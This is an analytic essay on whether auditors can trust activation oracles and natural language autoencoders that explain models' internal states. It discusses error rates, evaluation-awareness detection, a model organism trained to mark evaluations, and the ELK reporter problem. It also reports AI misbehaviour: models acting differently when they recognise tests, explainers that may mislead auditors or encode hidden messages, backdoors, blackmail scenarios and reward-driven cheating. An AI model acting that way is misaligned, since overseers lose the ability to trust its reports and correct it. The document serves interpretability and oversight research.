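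*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) reports Ruyant's proposal that chatbot outputs are a kind of fiction, props in a game of make-believe. Ruyant limits this to systems whose training doesn't include direct input from the world they describe. An oracle is trained on real activations paired with answers about them, so his view fits an oracle less well than it fits an ordinary chatbot.

### Taking an answer at face value

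Iizuka proposes classifying the beliefs people form rather than the machines. Someone who believes exactly what a statement says is treating its source as a testifier, while someone who uses the statement as a clue to something else is treating the source as an instrument. For example, a person who knows her clock runs ten minutes fast can read 1:55 and correctly believe that it is 1:45. This works only if the clock's error is stable, because she couldn't learn the time from a clock that was five minutes slow one day and four hours fast the next.

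For statements taken at face value, Iizuka shows how much a reader can gain by filtering. If the source is right with probability *a*, and the reader correctly tells true statements from false ones with probability *b*, then the chance that a statement she accepts is true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

With *a* at 60% and *b* at 90%, this is 93%. With the same reader, a source that is right only 21% of the time, like the oracle in the secret-word test, would reach 71%. If the reader can only guess (*b* = 50%), the result is just *a*. An auditor filters well when an explanation describes the input text, because she can read the text herself, but she has little to check the explanation against when it attributes a suspicion to the model.

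An activation oracle is hard to classify because it reads activations, as an instrument might, but answers in sentences like a witness. Researchers have used it in both ways. In the secret-word test, they took its answers at face value. Donnelly and colleagues used theirs more like a gauge, measuring only how strongly it favoured the word "evaluation" over "deployment", which did not require believing any statement it made.

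Karvonen and colleagues also ran a test in which the oracle's answer made sense only as a clue. They trained models to give bad advice in one area, such as risky investments, and subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's on the same harmless prompt. They gave the oracle the difference and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" The oracle's description could reveal what the training had changed, even though the difference wasn't a text. An auditing agent that read these descriptions averaged 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the area of bad advice. That average matched the result of an earlier method that needed tuning for each task.

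Oracles did better at scoring a fixed list of secret words than at answering freely, so the available evidence supports using them as instruments where possible. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* also cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

An auditor without such a list still needs the oracle's sentences. She could ask a human witness how he knows something, but an oracle doesn't expose the reasoning behind its answers. Karvonen and colleagues found that letting their auditing agent hold a longer conversation with the oracle didn't improve the agent's score.

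Šekrst's *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) proposes a test that applies whether or not the output is called testimony. The words must refer to the state they seem to report, and that state must have caused them. Šekrst studied chatbots' statements about their own minds and found that the usual denial of consciousness was almost absent from the large body of text used in early training but common in the small set of example dialogues used later. This suggests that the denial comes from those dialogues rather than from anything the model detects in itself. An NLA's phrases could have a similar origin, because its first training examples were another model's guesses about what a model might be thinking. For the Kyle report, Šekrst's second condition requires the same causal link as Thomson's argument about evidence, and only case-by-case evidence can establish that link.

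### The novice and the two experts

Explainers can also disagree. Suppose the NLA reports that Opus 4.6 suspects a test, and an oracle given the same activations answers "deployment". The auditor can't read activations, so she has no opinion of her own to judge them by. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem, and *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) observes that people now have to choose among AI "pseudoexperts" in the same way. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

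A novice usually can't judge an expert's arguments directly, because the premises are "esoteric", meaning she can't establish whether they are true. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while another leaves some unanswered, and Goldman counts this as a modest sign of greater expertise. He is more wary of quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can produce them too. With language models, smoothness is no sign of expertise. An oracle's one-word answer contains no argument to assess. A research agent's claims are easier to assess, because someone who couldn't have designed its experiments may be able to rerun them and read the results.

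Agreement helps only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman puts this in terms of a ratio. If X and Y are the experts and H is the claim, Y's agreement multiplies the odds of H by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y agrees with X 80% of the time when X is right and 20% when X is wrong, Y's agreement raises the odds that X is right fourfold. If Y agrees 80% of the time either way, Y's agreement leaves the odds unchanged. A guru's blind followers are the extreme case, because they always agree with him. Goldman concludes that such agreement adds no evidence, but the philosopher David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The number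 of followers could matter if they had good reasons for choosing their guru, because their choice would then be evidence of his reliability. Copies of an oracle haven't made any such choice, so Goldman's warning applies fully to them. Repeated answers from one oracle help measure how settled its answer is, but they don't count as extra witnesses.

Credentials are one kind of third-party appraisal, and an explainer's closest equivalent is a benchmark score. Goldman also thinks a novice can judge experts partly by their training, since people who learn from proven experts probably acquire similar skills. This inference is weak for oracles. Donnelly and colleagues trained their oracle with Karvonen and colleagues' original recipe, and it still did no better than guessing on one benchmark.

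Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a finding that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An oracle's developer may also have built the target model and want to release it. That is a good reason to value tests by outsiders, especially if the explainer clears the model of a fault, though it isn't evidence that any particular explanation is wrong.

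Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but a novice can't judge an expert's past answers if the whole subject is beyond her. He answers that a claim only experts can judge at one time may be one that anyone can check later. An astronomer may predict an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, and on that day anyone there can look up and see whether it happens. Likewise, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair. Questions with many possible answers are especially informative, because an expert is unlikely to get them right repeatedly by luck.

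Some explanations can later be checked in this way, such as the one that mentioned a rabbit before Opus 4.6 had finished its couplet. But no later event will make it obvious whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test. Even if the auditor saw how the model behaves in a more convincing scenario, she would still have to infer what it suspected in the original one.

An auditor with access to the target model can run experiments that neither explainer controls, which gives her one advantage over Goldman's novice. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways to choose between experts, assessing the issue oneself or assessing the people testifying, and calls the first extremely unpromising because experts have so much more training. Because the auditor can experiment on the model, she is often better off assessing the issue herself.

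### Competence and sincerity

Trusting a speaker means trusting both her competence and her sincerity, because she can mislead by being wrong or by not saying what she believes. Sincerity isn't a concern with an instrument such as a thermometer. According to Iizuka, the philosopher Billy Wheeler uses this difference to distinguish testifiers from instruments, and counts a machine as a testifier only if it can deceive or withhold information depending on the situation. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) adapts a similar pair of conditions to AI, competence and responsiveness to the needs of the people who rely on the source, without attributing beliefs or intentions to the AI. It also warns that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise its limits in a particular case.

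For an explainer, sincerity can mean that its answer matches what its own internal states represent. An insincere answer can then look the same from outside as one that fails for lack of ability. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes blind spots that would look like secret-keeping in a person but were more likely a side effect of training. An auditor therefore shouldn't take an omission as a sign of dishonesty.

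Sincerity matters more when the explainer is a copy of the target model, as oracles usually are, because the copy keeps most of the original network. If the target has learned to avoid a subject or describe itself favourably, the copy may have the same tendency, which would affect the answers the auditor most needs. An explainer that shares the target's goals might even mislead her deliberately, and its record on harmless test questions would then be poor evidence about its answers to the questions that matter.

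Using an unrelated model avoids this inheritance, but that model may be a less competent explainer. Karvonen and colleagues cite a finding by Li and colleagues that models explain their own computations better than a different model does. If no copy from before the suspect training exists, an auditor can use the current copy to find leads and an unrelated explainer or an experiment to confirm them. She should be most careful when the copy reports that nothing is wrong, because then she has no lead to follow.

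## From claims that can be checked to claims that cannot

An explainer's track record comes from questions with known answers, such as which secret word researchers trained into a model. Auditors mostly want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, intends to deceive someone, or the like, and nobody knows the answers to those questions for an ordinary model. Anthropic asks in its announcement of NLAs how anyone can tell whether an explanation is good without knowing the thought behind the activation. People who rely on an explainer for such questions have to use its accuracy on checkable claims to judge the rest.

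### How often NLAs are wrong about the text

The most easily checked claims in an NLA explanation are about the text the target model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked out the checkable claims, judged whether each was true, and sorted them by specificity into claims about themes (such as "The text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty"), entities (such as a person) and details (such as a quotation). According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the claims about themes were right, compared with 28% for entities and 24% for details.

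Most of the false claims were at least related to the subject, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

Lek and colleagues examined four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One judge model compared each claim with the source text. Another received only the explanation and had to answer questions about the text and pick its true continuation from ten candidates.

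| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

An explanation can therefore be mostly wrong and still convey a lot about the text. One source passage gave Jonn Hart as the stage name of a man whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave three wrong real names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, but a reader would correctly gather that the passage revealed someone's real name. The last column may also overstate the errors, because a correct statement about what the model predicts will come next could count as unsupported if the text doesn't contain it.

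The rate can also rise, as it did in all three models that Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the reconstruction stage of training on Qwen2.5-7B. Lek and colleagues' Flow-NLA rewards an explanation for narrowing down the range of possible activations, not just for improving a single best guess. It lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen and from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma-3-12B, while the explanations stayed about as informative.

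### Whether errors about the text discredit the rest

Šekrst and Geld propose that auditors treat the error rate on checkable claims as a lower bound on the error rate for uncheckable ones. For Opus 4.6, auditors would assume that a claim about the model's thinking has at least a 36% chance of being wrong if it resembles a claim about a theme, and at least a 76% chance if it resembles a claim about a detail. Deciding which it resembles is another reference-class problem. "The model suspects a test" sounds like a theme, while "it thinks the scenario was designed to manipulate it" is closer to a detail.

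This is a sensible default for a cautious auditor, but the rate isn't really a lower bound. Šekrst and Geld treat it as one because claims about a model's processing are harder to verify than claims about the text. That difficulty doesn't change how many errors the explainer makes, only how many people find. An NLA reads one activation, which may not contain the name of a chronicle but may well contain whatever is shaping the model's next sentence. The NLA could therefore be more reliable about the model's thinking than about the text, or less. The errors do show that the NLA fills gaps with plausible inventions, and nothing suggests that it stops doing so when it describes the model's thinking.

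People's reports about themselves similarly vary in reliability. Šekrst and Geld imagine someone who says that coriander tastes like soap to her and that this is why she left a restaurant early. Listeners have good reason to believe her about the taste. But her explanation for leaving is a claim about a cause, and the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people are often wrong about the causes of their own behaviour while sounding just as sure. Her accuracy about tastes is therefore a poor guide to whether she is right about her motives.

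### Whether accuracy about the text would support the rest

Even if a better NLA made no mistakes about the text, an auditor would have little reason to believe what it wrote about the model's thinking, because an explainer can get the text right without learning anything else. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with two older kinds of explainer. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model's computation and has the model describe it, with no special training. LIT, a forerunner of activation oracles, trains a model to answer questions about activations. The test questions were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

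Li and colleagues then gave the same questions to a model that had the input text but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, this model averaged 64%, the same as LIT and well above Patchscopes at 38%. With Ministral-8B, it averaged 68%, against 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. A good score on these questions is therefore no evidence that an explainer has read anything in the target model beyond its input, such as its beliefs, because an explainer that only reconstructs the input text could score just as well.

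In another experiment, Li and colleagues used explainers and target models with different knowledge, and found that the explainers often answered from their own knowledge. An auditor who asks about the target's beliefs could therefore get an answer based on the explainer's. When the explainer is a copy of the target, the two will usually agree, so she may never notice this.

A better test keeps the text the same and changes the information hidden in the target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) runs this test on secret-word models. Three of them share the same original model, chat format and user message but have different secret words. An explainer that only reconstructs the text could not tell them apart before they begin to reply. The test therefore controls for text reconstruction, but a secret word is still simpler than a suspicion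 or an intention.

### Two reporters with the same record

The general form of this worry predates NLAs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. In some of those plans, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so the video still shows it. To predict that video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore train a "reporter", an added component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases that people understand well enough to label.

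Two very different reporters could do well in this training. The *direct translator* converts what the system represents into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. They give the same answers whenever people judge the situation correctly, so no score on correctly labelled cases can distinguish them. Their answers differ when the camera fools people, and the developers built the reporter for those cases. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training cases, the human simulator even scores higher, because it matches all 1,000 labels while the direct translator matches 990.

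An explainer of the second kind would call the Kyle scenario constructed because a thoughtful reader would, even if Opus 4.6 hadn't noticed that it was. The first stage of NLA training comes close to producing such an explainer, because the NLA learns from Claude's guesses about a model's thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt for these guesses "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they didn't study carefully. Later training rewards information from the activation, but it may leave habits from the first stage in place wherever they don't harm reconstruction.

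Christiano and colleagues thought honest reporting was plausible, because the system has already worked out what is happening and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. But they wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected a method if they could conceive of one way it might fail. Their argument therefore shows that a system with a perfect record could be a human simulator, but not that this is likely.

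A contribution to the forum discussion *Article review discovering latent knowledge Burns Ye et al* disputes the related assumption that imperfect grading will select for a model that exploits the grader. Training strengthens whichever computations led to the rewarded answers, and these need not include a model of the grader's mistakes. This is a fair objection to the claim that labelling errors guarantee a human simulator, but it doesn't undermine the main argument, because the two reporters are indistinguishable even when every label is correct.

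Other replies propose changing the training to favour the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews 197 proposals from its contest. In one popular proposal, the reporter is rewarded when its answers help a second model guess the system's activations, which is very close to how NLAs are trained. The Center objected that a reporter could pass on information through its choice of words, or by giving arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. Developers could reduce this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. But where people can't tell whether someone has tampered with the camera, the reporter could still use its answer to that question as part of a code. Dingeto's small NLAs, in which false words came to stand for something else, suggest that this kind of coding can happen in practice.

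Another proposal rewarded answers that vary with the system's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. According to the Alignment Research Center, a reporter could still earn the reward by using the state as a source of random numbers and describing a made-up situation that fits the video. An NLA does something similar when it names a chronicle that would suit a passage but doesn't appear in it.

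Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that an NLA receives only one activation, and they speculate that this makes it less able to draw conclusions of its own. A target model asked afterwards whether the transcript came from a test could reread everything and notice clues it had missed, or it could lie. They also suggest that an NLA may report honestly even if the target would not, because its training rewards it for conveying the whole activation. The first point has some merit, since a human simulator needs to know what a person would see. But a single activation can contain much of the information in the text. Li and colleagues reconstructed inputs from single activations, and answers based on these reconstructions matched Patchscopes on three of six sets of questions. It is probably relatively easy to recover that a plot is about blackmail and looks staged.

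### Indirect tests of suspicion

Even when researchers have no correct answers to check an explainer against, they can change how likely a model is to suspect it is being tested and see whether the explainer's reports change too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Opus 4.6 in three ways. Each time, they sampled 50 explanations per transcript and checked them for any mention of a test.

They first compared 16 evaluations with real use, treating the two flagged coding sessions out of 50 as a noise floor of about 4%. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Rates were also low in real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to bypass safeguards, which suggests that the explainer doesn't report a test whenever the subject is unpleasant. But with only 50 sessions, the noise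 floor could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. A rate of 6% on an evaluation could therefore be noise, while the 26% on SWE-bench Verified is hard to attribute to it.

In the second test, they steered the model's activations towards or away from awareness of testing. The rate rose and fell as predicted on all six evaluations they tried, including exam benchmarks on which the model never mentioned a test. In the third, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though some of the drops were no larger than noise.

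Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but deny that these results show it to be a belief, because a state that represented artificial prompts or exam formats would respond in the same way. The chemistry example supports their objection, since the rewrite removed the exam format along with the reason for suspicion. It is difficult to distinguish a belief about being tested from a representation of the prompt, because almost anything that would make a model suspect a test is also a feature of the prompt. The distinction may not matter for some decisions. If a state that tracks artificial prompts makes a model behave better, a company should discount the test result whether or not the state is a belief. But the company would need evidence that the state affects behaviour, and how often explanations mention suspicion doesn't provide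 it.

The blackmail evaluation was the only one where the model's written suspicion exceeded 5%, so it is where readers can most easily check the NLA method, though only partially. The NLA rate there was lower than the written rate, which means the method missed some suspicion.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude only that their measure and the model's suspicion are "directionally related". They don't claim that the measure is calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The rate depends heavily on how many explanations they sample. If 0.5% of explanations mentioned a test, independently of one another, 50 samples would flag 22% of transcripts and 200 would flag 63%. The measure is useful for comparing evaluations under the same procedure, but an auditor can't use it to determine how likely it is that Opus 4.6 suspected a test in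 the Kyle transcript.

### A model with a planted answer key

To score an explainer on individual prompts, researchers need to know which prompts the model recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues explain why the usual labels don't show this. Asking the model changes its input, so the answer may not reflect what it recognised the first time. Sorting prompts by their source doesn't work either, because a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and some real users test chatbots for fun.

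Their solution was the model organism that writes a section sign when it recognises an evaluation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company whose "X100" models add the sign whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training on edited examples discouraged the model from discussing evaluations or the sign in its reasoning. In the main experiments, they used a system prompt to tell the model that it was an X100.

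There is good evidence that the model connects the sign with evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers, and in 94.3% when the system prompt said that the model was under evaluation. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, it appeared in 99.7% of answers, but in 0.1% when the prompt said that this was not an evaluation. These results show that the model follows the rule when told which situation it is in. It is less certain how well it distinguishes the two situations without being told. The sign tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked on a test-like question (a correlation of 0.42), but not where it had remarked that the user might be testing it (−0.09).

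Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign with three methods. They asked activation oracles whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to look for a pattern associated with evaluation. They also used the Jacobian Lens to translate activations into scores for words, and compared the scores of words about evaluation with those of words about deployment. They built all three methods on the original model, so none could have learned what the sign meant. The table gives the AUC for the best version of each method, using activations from just before the model began reasoning.

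| Benchmark | Activation oracle | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.562 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.716 | 0.850 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 0.702 | 0.512 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (tasks edited to hint at a test) | 0.517 | 0.527 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.632 | 0.661 | 0.717 |

Even these modest figures overstate the oracle's performance, because the researchers chose the best of 18 ways to read its answer after seeing the results. With its best readout selected in the same way, the original model without oracle training reached a median of 0.580, so the training added only about 0.05. The oracle did no better with activations from the model's reasoning, which counts against the possibility that it did poorly because the model didn't recognise the test until it began to reason.

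Even a high score would not have been conclusive, however, because every BBH prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, far better than any of the three methods. An explainer that only described the prompt, as the human simulator does, would therefore have the best record on this benchmark and could appear to report what was happening inside the model.

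The organism also provides little evidence about cases like Kyle's. Donnelly and colleagues ran it on Agentic Misalignment, a set of simulated office situations in which a model can resort to blackmail. The sign appeared in 0.2% of runs, and in only 0.4% when the prompt said that the model was under evaluation. The original model had written about possibly being tested in 13.5% of the runs they judged. The organism therefore provides almost no positive cases of the kind of suspicion that matters most here.

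It is also unclear whether a planted belief is easier or harder to read than a natural one. The organism has to carry its recognition forward to write the sign, which might make the recognition easier to find than a suspicion the model never expresses. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that the sign is itself a kind of expression, so the awareness isn't fully hidden. But training may have stored the recognition in a form that explainers built on the original model can't read. The results also come from one model and one training method.

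A stronger test could combine this design with the secret-word models that receive identical text. Researchers could train two models to treat different things as signs of a test, then give both the same prompts. If an explainer correctly reported suspicion in one model but not the other, it couldn't be relying on the prompt alone.

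## Whether a record on small models carries over to frontier systems

Researchers have tested explainers mostly on fairly small models, often with deliberately planted traits, but auditors want to use them on the newest and most capable models, whose faults are unintended.

An activation oracle for Gemma-2-9B can't simply be used on Claude, because it was trained to read one model's activations and each model encodes information differently. Karvonen and colleagues trained a separate oracle for each of their four models and applied it only to that model or to fine-tuned variants of it. A company that follows their recipe for a new model therefore gets a new explainer with no track record, and can only hope that the recipe works as well as it did before. By contrast, the same Claude-based research agent can study both GPT-2 Small and a much larger model, though its experiments still have to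 suit each one.

### When an error rate carries over

Suppose an explainer is wrong in 2% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones. If a tenth of the test cases are hard, its overall error rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

If six tenths of the cases in real use are hard, the rate becomes

0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8%.

The explainer's error rate on each type of case is unchanged. Testers who recorded the results for each type can predict the higher figure by reweighting, or combining the two error rates in the new proportions. This works only if the error rate within each type is the same in both populations. If the explainer instead gets 40% of a frontier model's hard cases wrong, its true error rate is 24.8%, but reweighting still gives 12.8%.

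Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. A test of 1,000 cases would include only 100 hard ones, and the reweighted figure depends mainly on those. The margin of error is therefore about 5 points on the 12.8%, compared with about 1 point on the 3.8%. If the rates within each type stay the same, an auditor who doesn't know the proportions in real use can use the worst type's rate, 20%, as a ceiling for the overall rate.

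Reweighting can't correct for a type of case that the tests never contained, because that type has no measured error rate. Suppose 5% of live explanations concern a model that hides something from its own developers, and no test included such a model. The explainer could be right about all of them or none, so if the other 95% have an error rate of 12.8%, the overall rate is somewhere between 12.2% and 17.2%. The untested 5% may be the explanations that matter most to the audit, even if the overall range is tolerable.

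Researchers can't safely guess which tools will stay accurate on unfamiliar data. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected classifiers built from a few sparse-autoencoder features to generalize better than ordinary ones, because people could understand how they worked. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this was mostly false. The team now recommends judging methods by "proxy tasks", objective tests that track progress towards the real goal. This is good advice, but success on a proxy task carries over to the real goal only under the same condition as any other record.

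### The size of the target model

A larger model could be harder to explain, because its activations probably hold more information while an NLA explanation stays at a few hundred tokens. It could also be easier to explain if larger models represent ideas such as "this is a test" more distinctly. An explainer built from a larger model should also write and reason better.

Karvonen and colleagues found that their recipe worked to some degree on Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. More varied training questions generally helped, and the full mixture gave the best result in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. Training took only 90 hours of chip time even for the 70-billion-parameter model, so compute was not much of an obstacle at those sizes.

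But these results don't isolate the effect of size, because the tasks differed too. In the three tests with hidden secrets, the highest and lowest scores both came from Gemma, and the score for the much larger Llama fell in between. The biography test is closer to a comparison across models, and the oracle for Haiku 3.5 did more than twice as well on it as the oracles for the open models. However, the researchers trained the Haiku oracle somewhat differently, and the open models had not learned the biographies robustly.

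Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They tested each on five tasks where they could anticipate what an activation should contain. All three NLAs used the same training text and a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, but they chose the settings and training budget separately for each. They therefore describe the results as "independent demonstrations rather than a controlled comparison across model scale". The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest reconstruction scores throughout, but it did best on four of the five tasks.

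This is encouraging because the method at least didn't break down on the largest of the three models, but it doesn't show that NLAs read larger models more accurately. Opus may encode the tested information more clearly, or its verbalizer, as a copy of Opus, may be better at guessing a whole situation from a fragment of it. Such guessing could raise scores considerably, since the researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full input text would probably score highly on all five tasks. On the classification task, the Opus NLA improved only from 83% to 86% during reconstruction training, so it already had most of its accuracy after learning from Claude's summaries.

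Activation oracles built from Opus 4.6 also failed in familiar ways. One of them, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an unrelated story about memorable brand names. Others, first trained to reproduce text from two or three million activations, ignored the question on one test and tried to reproduce the preceding text. A capable target model didn't prevent these failures, but better training might, since the researchers used a single, narrow set of questions to train these oracles.

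Researchers could isolate the effect of size by taking several models from one family, planting the same trait in each, and giving every explainer the same training budget. They would also need a text-only control like the one Li and colleagues used, to avoid mistaking a larger model's better guesses for a better reading of the activations.

### Planted and natural traits

A planted trait usually comes from brief, narrow training, which can leave a strong trace in nearly every activation. An explainer might find that trace easily and still miss a tendency that a model acquired gradually and shows only in some situations. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this advantage by making general chat 90% of the training data for their secret-word and user-gender models. Planted traits can also be harder to find than natural ones, such as replying in Russian by mistake, because researchers often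 train models to conceal the planted traits.

NLAs have helped to explain several natural faults in frontier models, including the Russian replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used them to investigate "answer thrashing", in which Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 to a problem although its working consistently gave 24. The team already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers. These cases are good evidence that explanations can be useful outside tests with planted faults. However, nobody can calculate a success rate from them without knowing how many other leads the auditors abandoned.

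Researchers can measure a success rate on natural behaviour if the model's own answers reveal what it did. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) does this for Qwen3.6-27B with two tests of tendencies that nobody planted in the model. The first concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The correct label depends on whether the model's judgment of a moral dilemma shifts towards the user's stated view. The second pairs a harmless science question with a dangerous context, and the label depends on whether the model changes its answer under that pressure.

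An activation oracle had a mean AUC of 0.796 across the study's five evaluations. In the closely related Qwen3.5-27B, the best oracle readout on the planted section sign had a median AUC of 0.632. The oracles and tasks differed, so this doesn't prove that natural behaviour is easier to read, but it is a reason not to assume that planted tests always make explainers look better than they are.

Whether a fault is visible in the text may matter more. The same study's new method did only about as well as the best existing one on examples from WeirdChat, a collection of prompts that lead models to falsely claim that they are human or have run code. This may be because readers can often see from the transcript that no code ran, so access to the model's internals adds little.

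Some test cases fall between planted and natural ones. For example, researchers can exaggerate the faults in a realistic training process that rewards a model for completing tasks, until the model learns to cheat. The cheating then develops much as it might in ordinary training, but the researchers know less precisely what the model has learned than if they had planted the behavior.

### An explainer's ability compared with the target's

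In many tests, the explainer is far more capable than its target, as when Claude Opus 4.1 studied GPT-2 Small. A company examining its best model has no more capable explainer to use. A weaker explainer might not understand a difficult proof or an ingenious way around a security check, and could describe something simpler instead. An explainer copied from the target avoids this gap and may also interpret the target's activations more easily.

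*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* provides some evidence about how much a shared origin helps. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions, in a separate observer role, about what it had done or would do in its normal role as an assistant. The observer has the same weights as the assistant and can draw on the computation behind the assistant's answers, including whatever the assistant didn't write down. The researchers then trained two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, on the same data. The table shows how well each method detected the assistant's behaviour.

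| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Observer with the assistant's weights | 0.907 |
| Same training, without a separate observer role | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small trained as an observer | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super trained as an observer | 0.647 |

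The two larger models did much worse than the observer with the same data, which suggests that access to the target's own computation helps. But that access may not explain the whole gap. The two larger models may have been poor monitors, since an outside model that read the transcript reached 0.828 without this training. The observer also lost its advantage when the methods reasoned before stating a probability. It then scored 0.823, about the same as an outside model reading the transcript.

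These results favour building a frontier model's explainer from the model itself, though the explainer may then share the model's blind spots. Companies also keep training a model after building its explainer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually start their frontier NLAs from early versions of a model, and they say the NLAs also seem to work on related versions, but they didn't study this carefully. Training an explainer can also change the target if the two share weights. In the observer study, the other methods all did better on average on the retrained assistant, so a record from one version may not hold for the other.

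### Unwritten reasoning and awareness of tests

An auditor can check an explanation against a model's written reasoning, but not when a model such as Claude Mythos 5.2 reasons without writing out its steps. Those steps may also span several layers and tokens, while an NLA reads one activation at a time. However, if more of the reasoning takes place in the activations, an explainer may find more there.

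Some of that information may be in a form that no explainer can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model may be unable to state its trigger even though other interpretability tools can detect it. The researchers don't know whether NLAs would find safety-relevant information of this kind. They haven't encountered the problem in their auditing so far, but an auditor might not notice it.

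A model that recognises tests creates a more direct problem, because being tested changes what it computes. This happened with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that when Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with recognising evaluations from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. That figure still doesn't show how often the model misbehaves in real use, because the subtraction only partly corrected for the model's awareness of being tested.

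A target model's awareness of being tested could distort an explainer's record in either direction. The explainer might learn to recognise deception from activations that also contain suspicion of a test, then miss it in ordinary work where that suspicion is absent. Or it might do better in ordinary work, where the activations contain nothing about testing to distract it. A test in which the target never misbehaves also can't show whether the explainer would miss misbehaviour. Testers can partly address this by reporting results separately for transcripts in which the target shows signs of recognising a test.

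### Checking a random sample of live explanations

A company can measure the explainer's errors in actual use instead of predicting how well a record will transfer. It takes a random sample of the explainer's explanations of the frontier model and checks each one thoroughly. Because the sample comes from actual use, it includes natural traits and hard cases in roughly their real proportions.

Suppose an explainer has written 10,000 explanations and auditors find no errors in a random 300. By the usual 95% bound, up to about 1% of the explanations, or about 100, could still be wrong, and the auditors wouldn't know which ones. If a single explanation conceals something dangerous, the sample has only a 3% chance of including it.

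This calculation assumes that the auditors catch every error in the sample. If their check misses a fifth of errors, a clean sample limits only the errors that it can detect. With *n* explanations in the sample and a check that catches a share *s* of errors, the bound becomes approximately

3 / (*n* × *s*).

For *n* = 300 and *s* = 0.8, this is 1.25%, or about 125 wrong explanations. The formula also assumes that the check catches every kind of error equally well. If the check never catches false reports of suspicion, a clean sample of any size puts no bound on how common they are.

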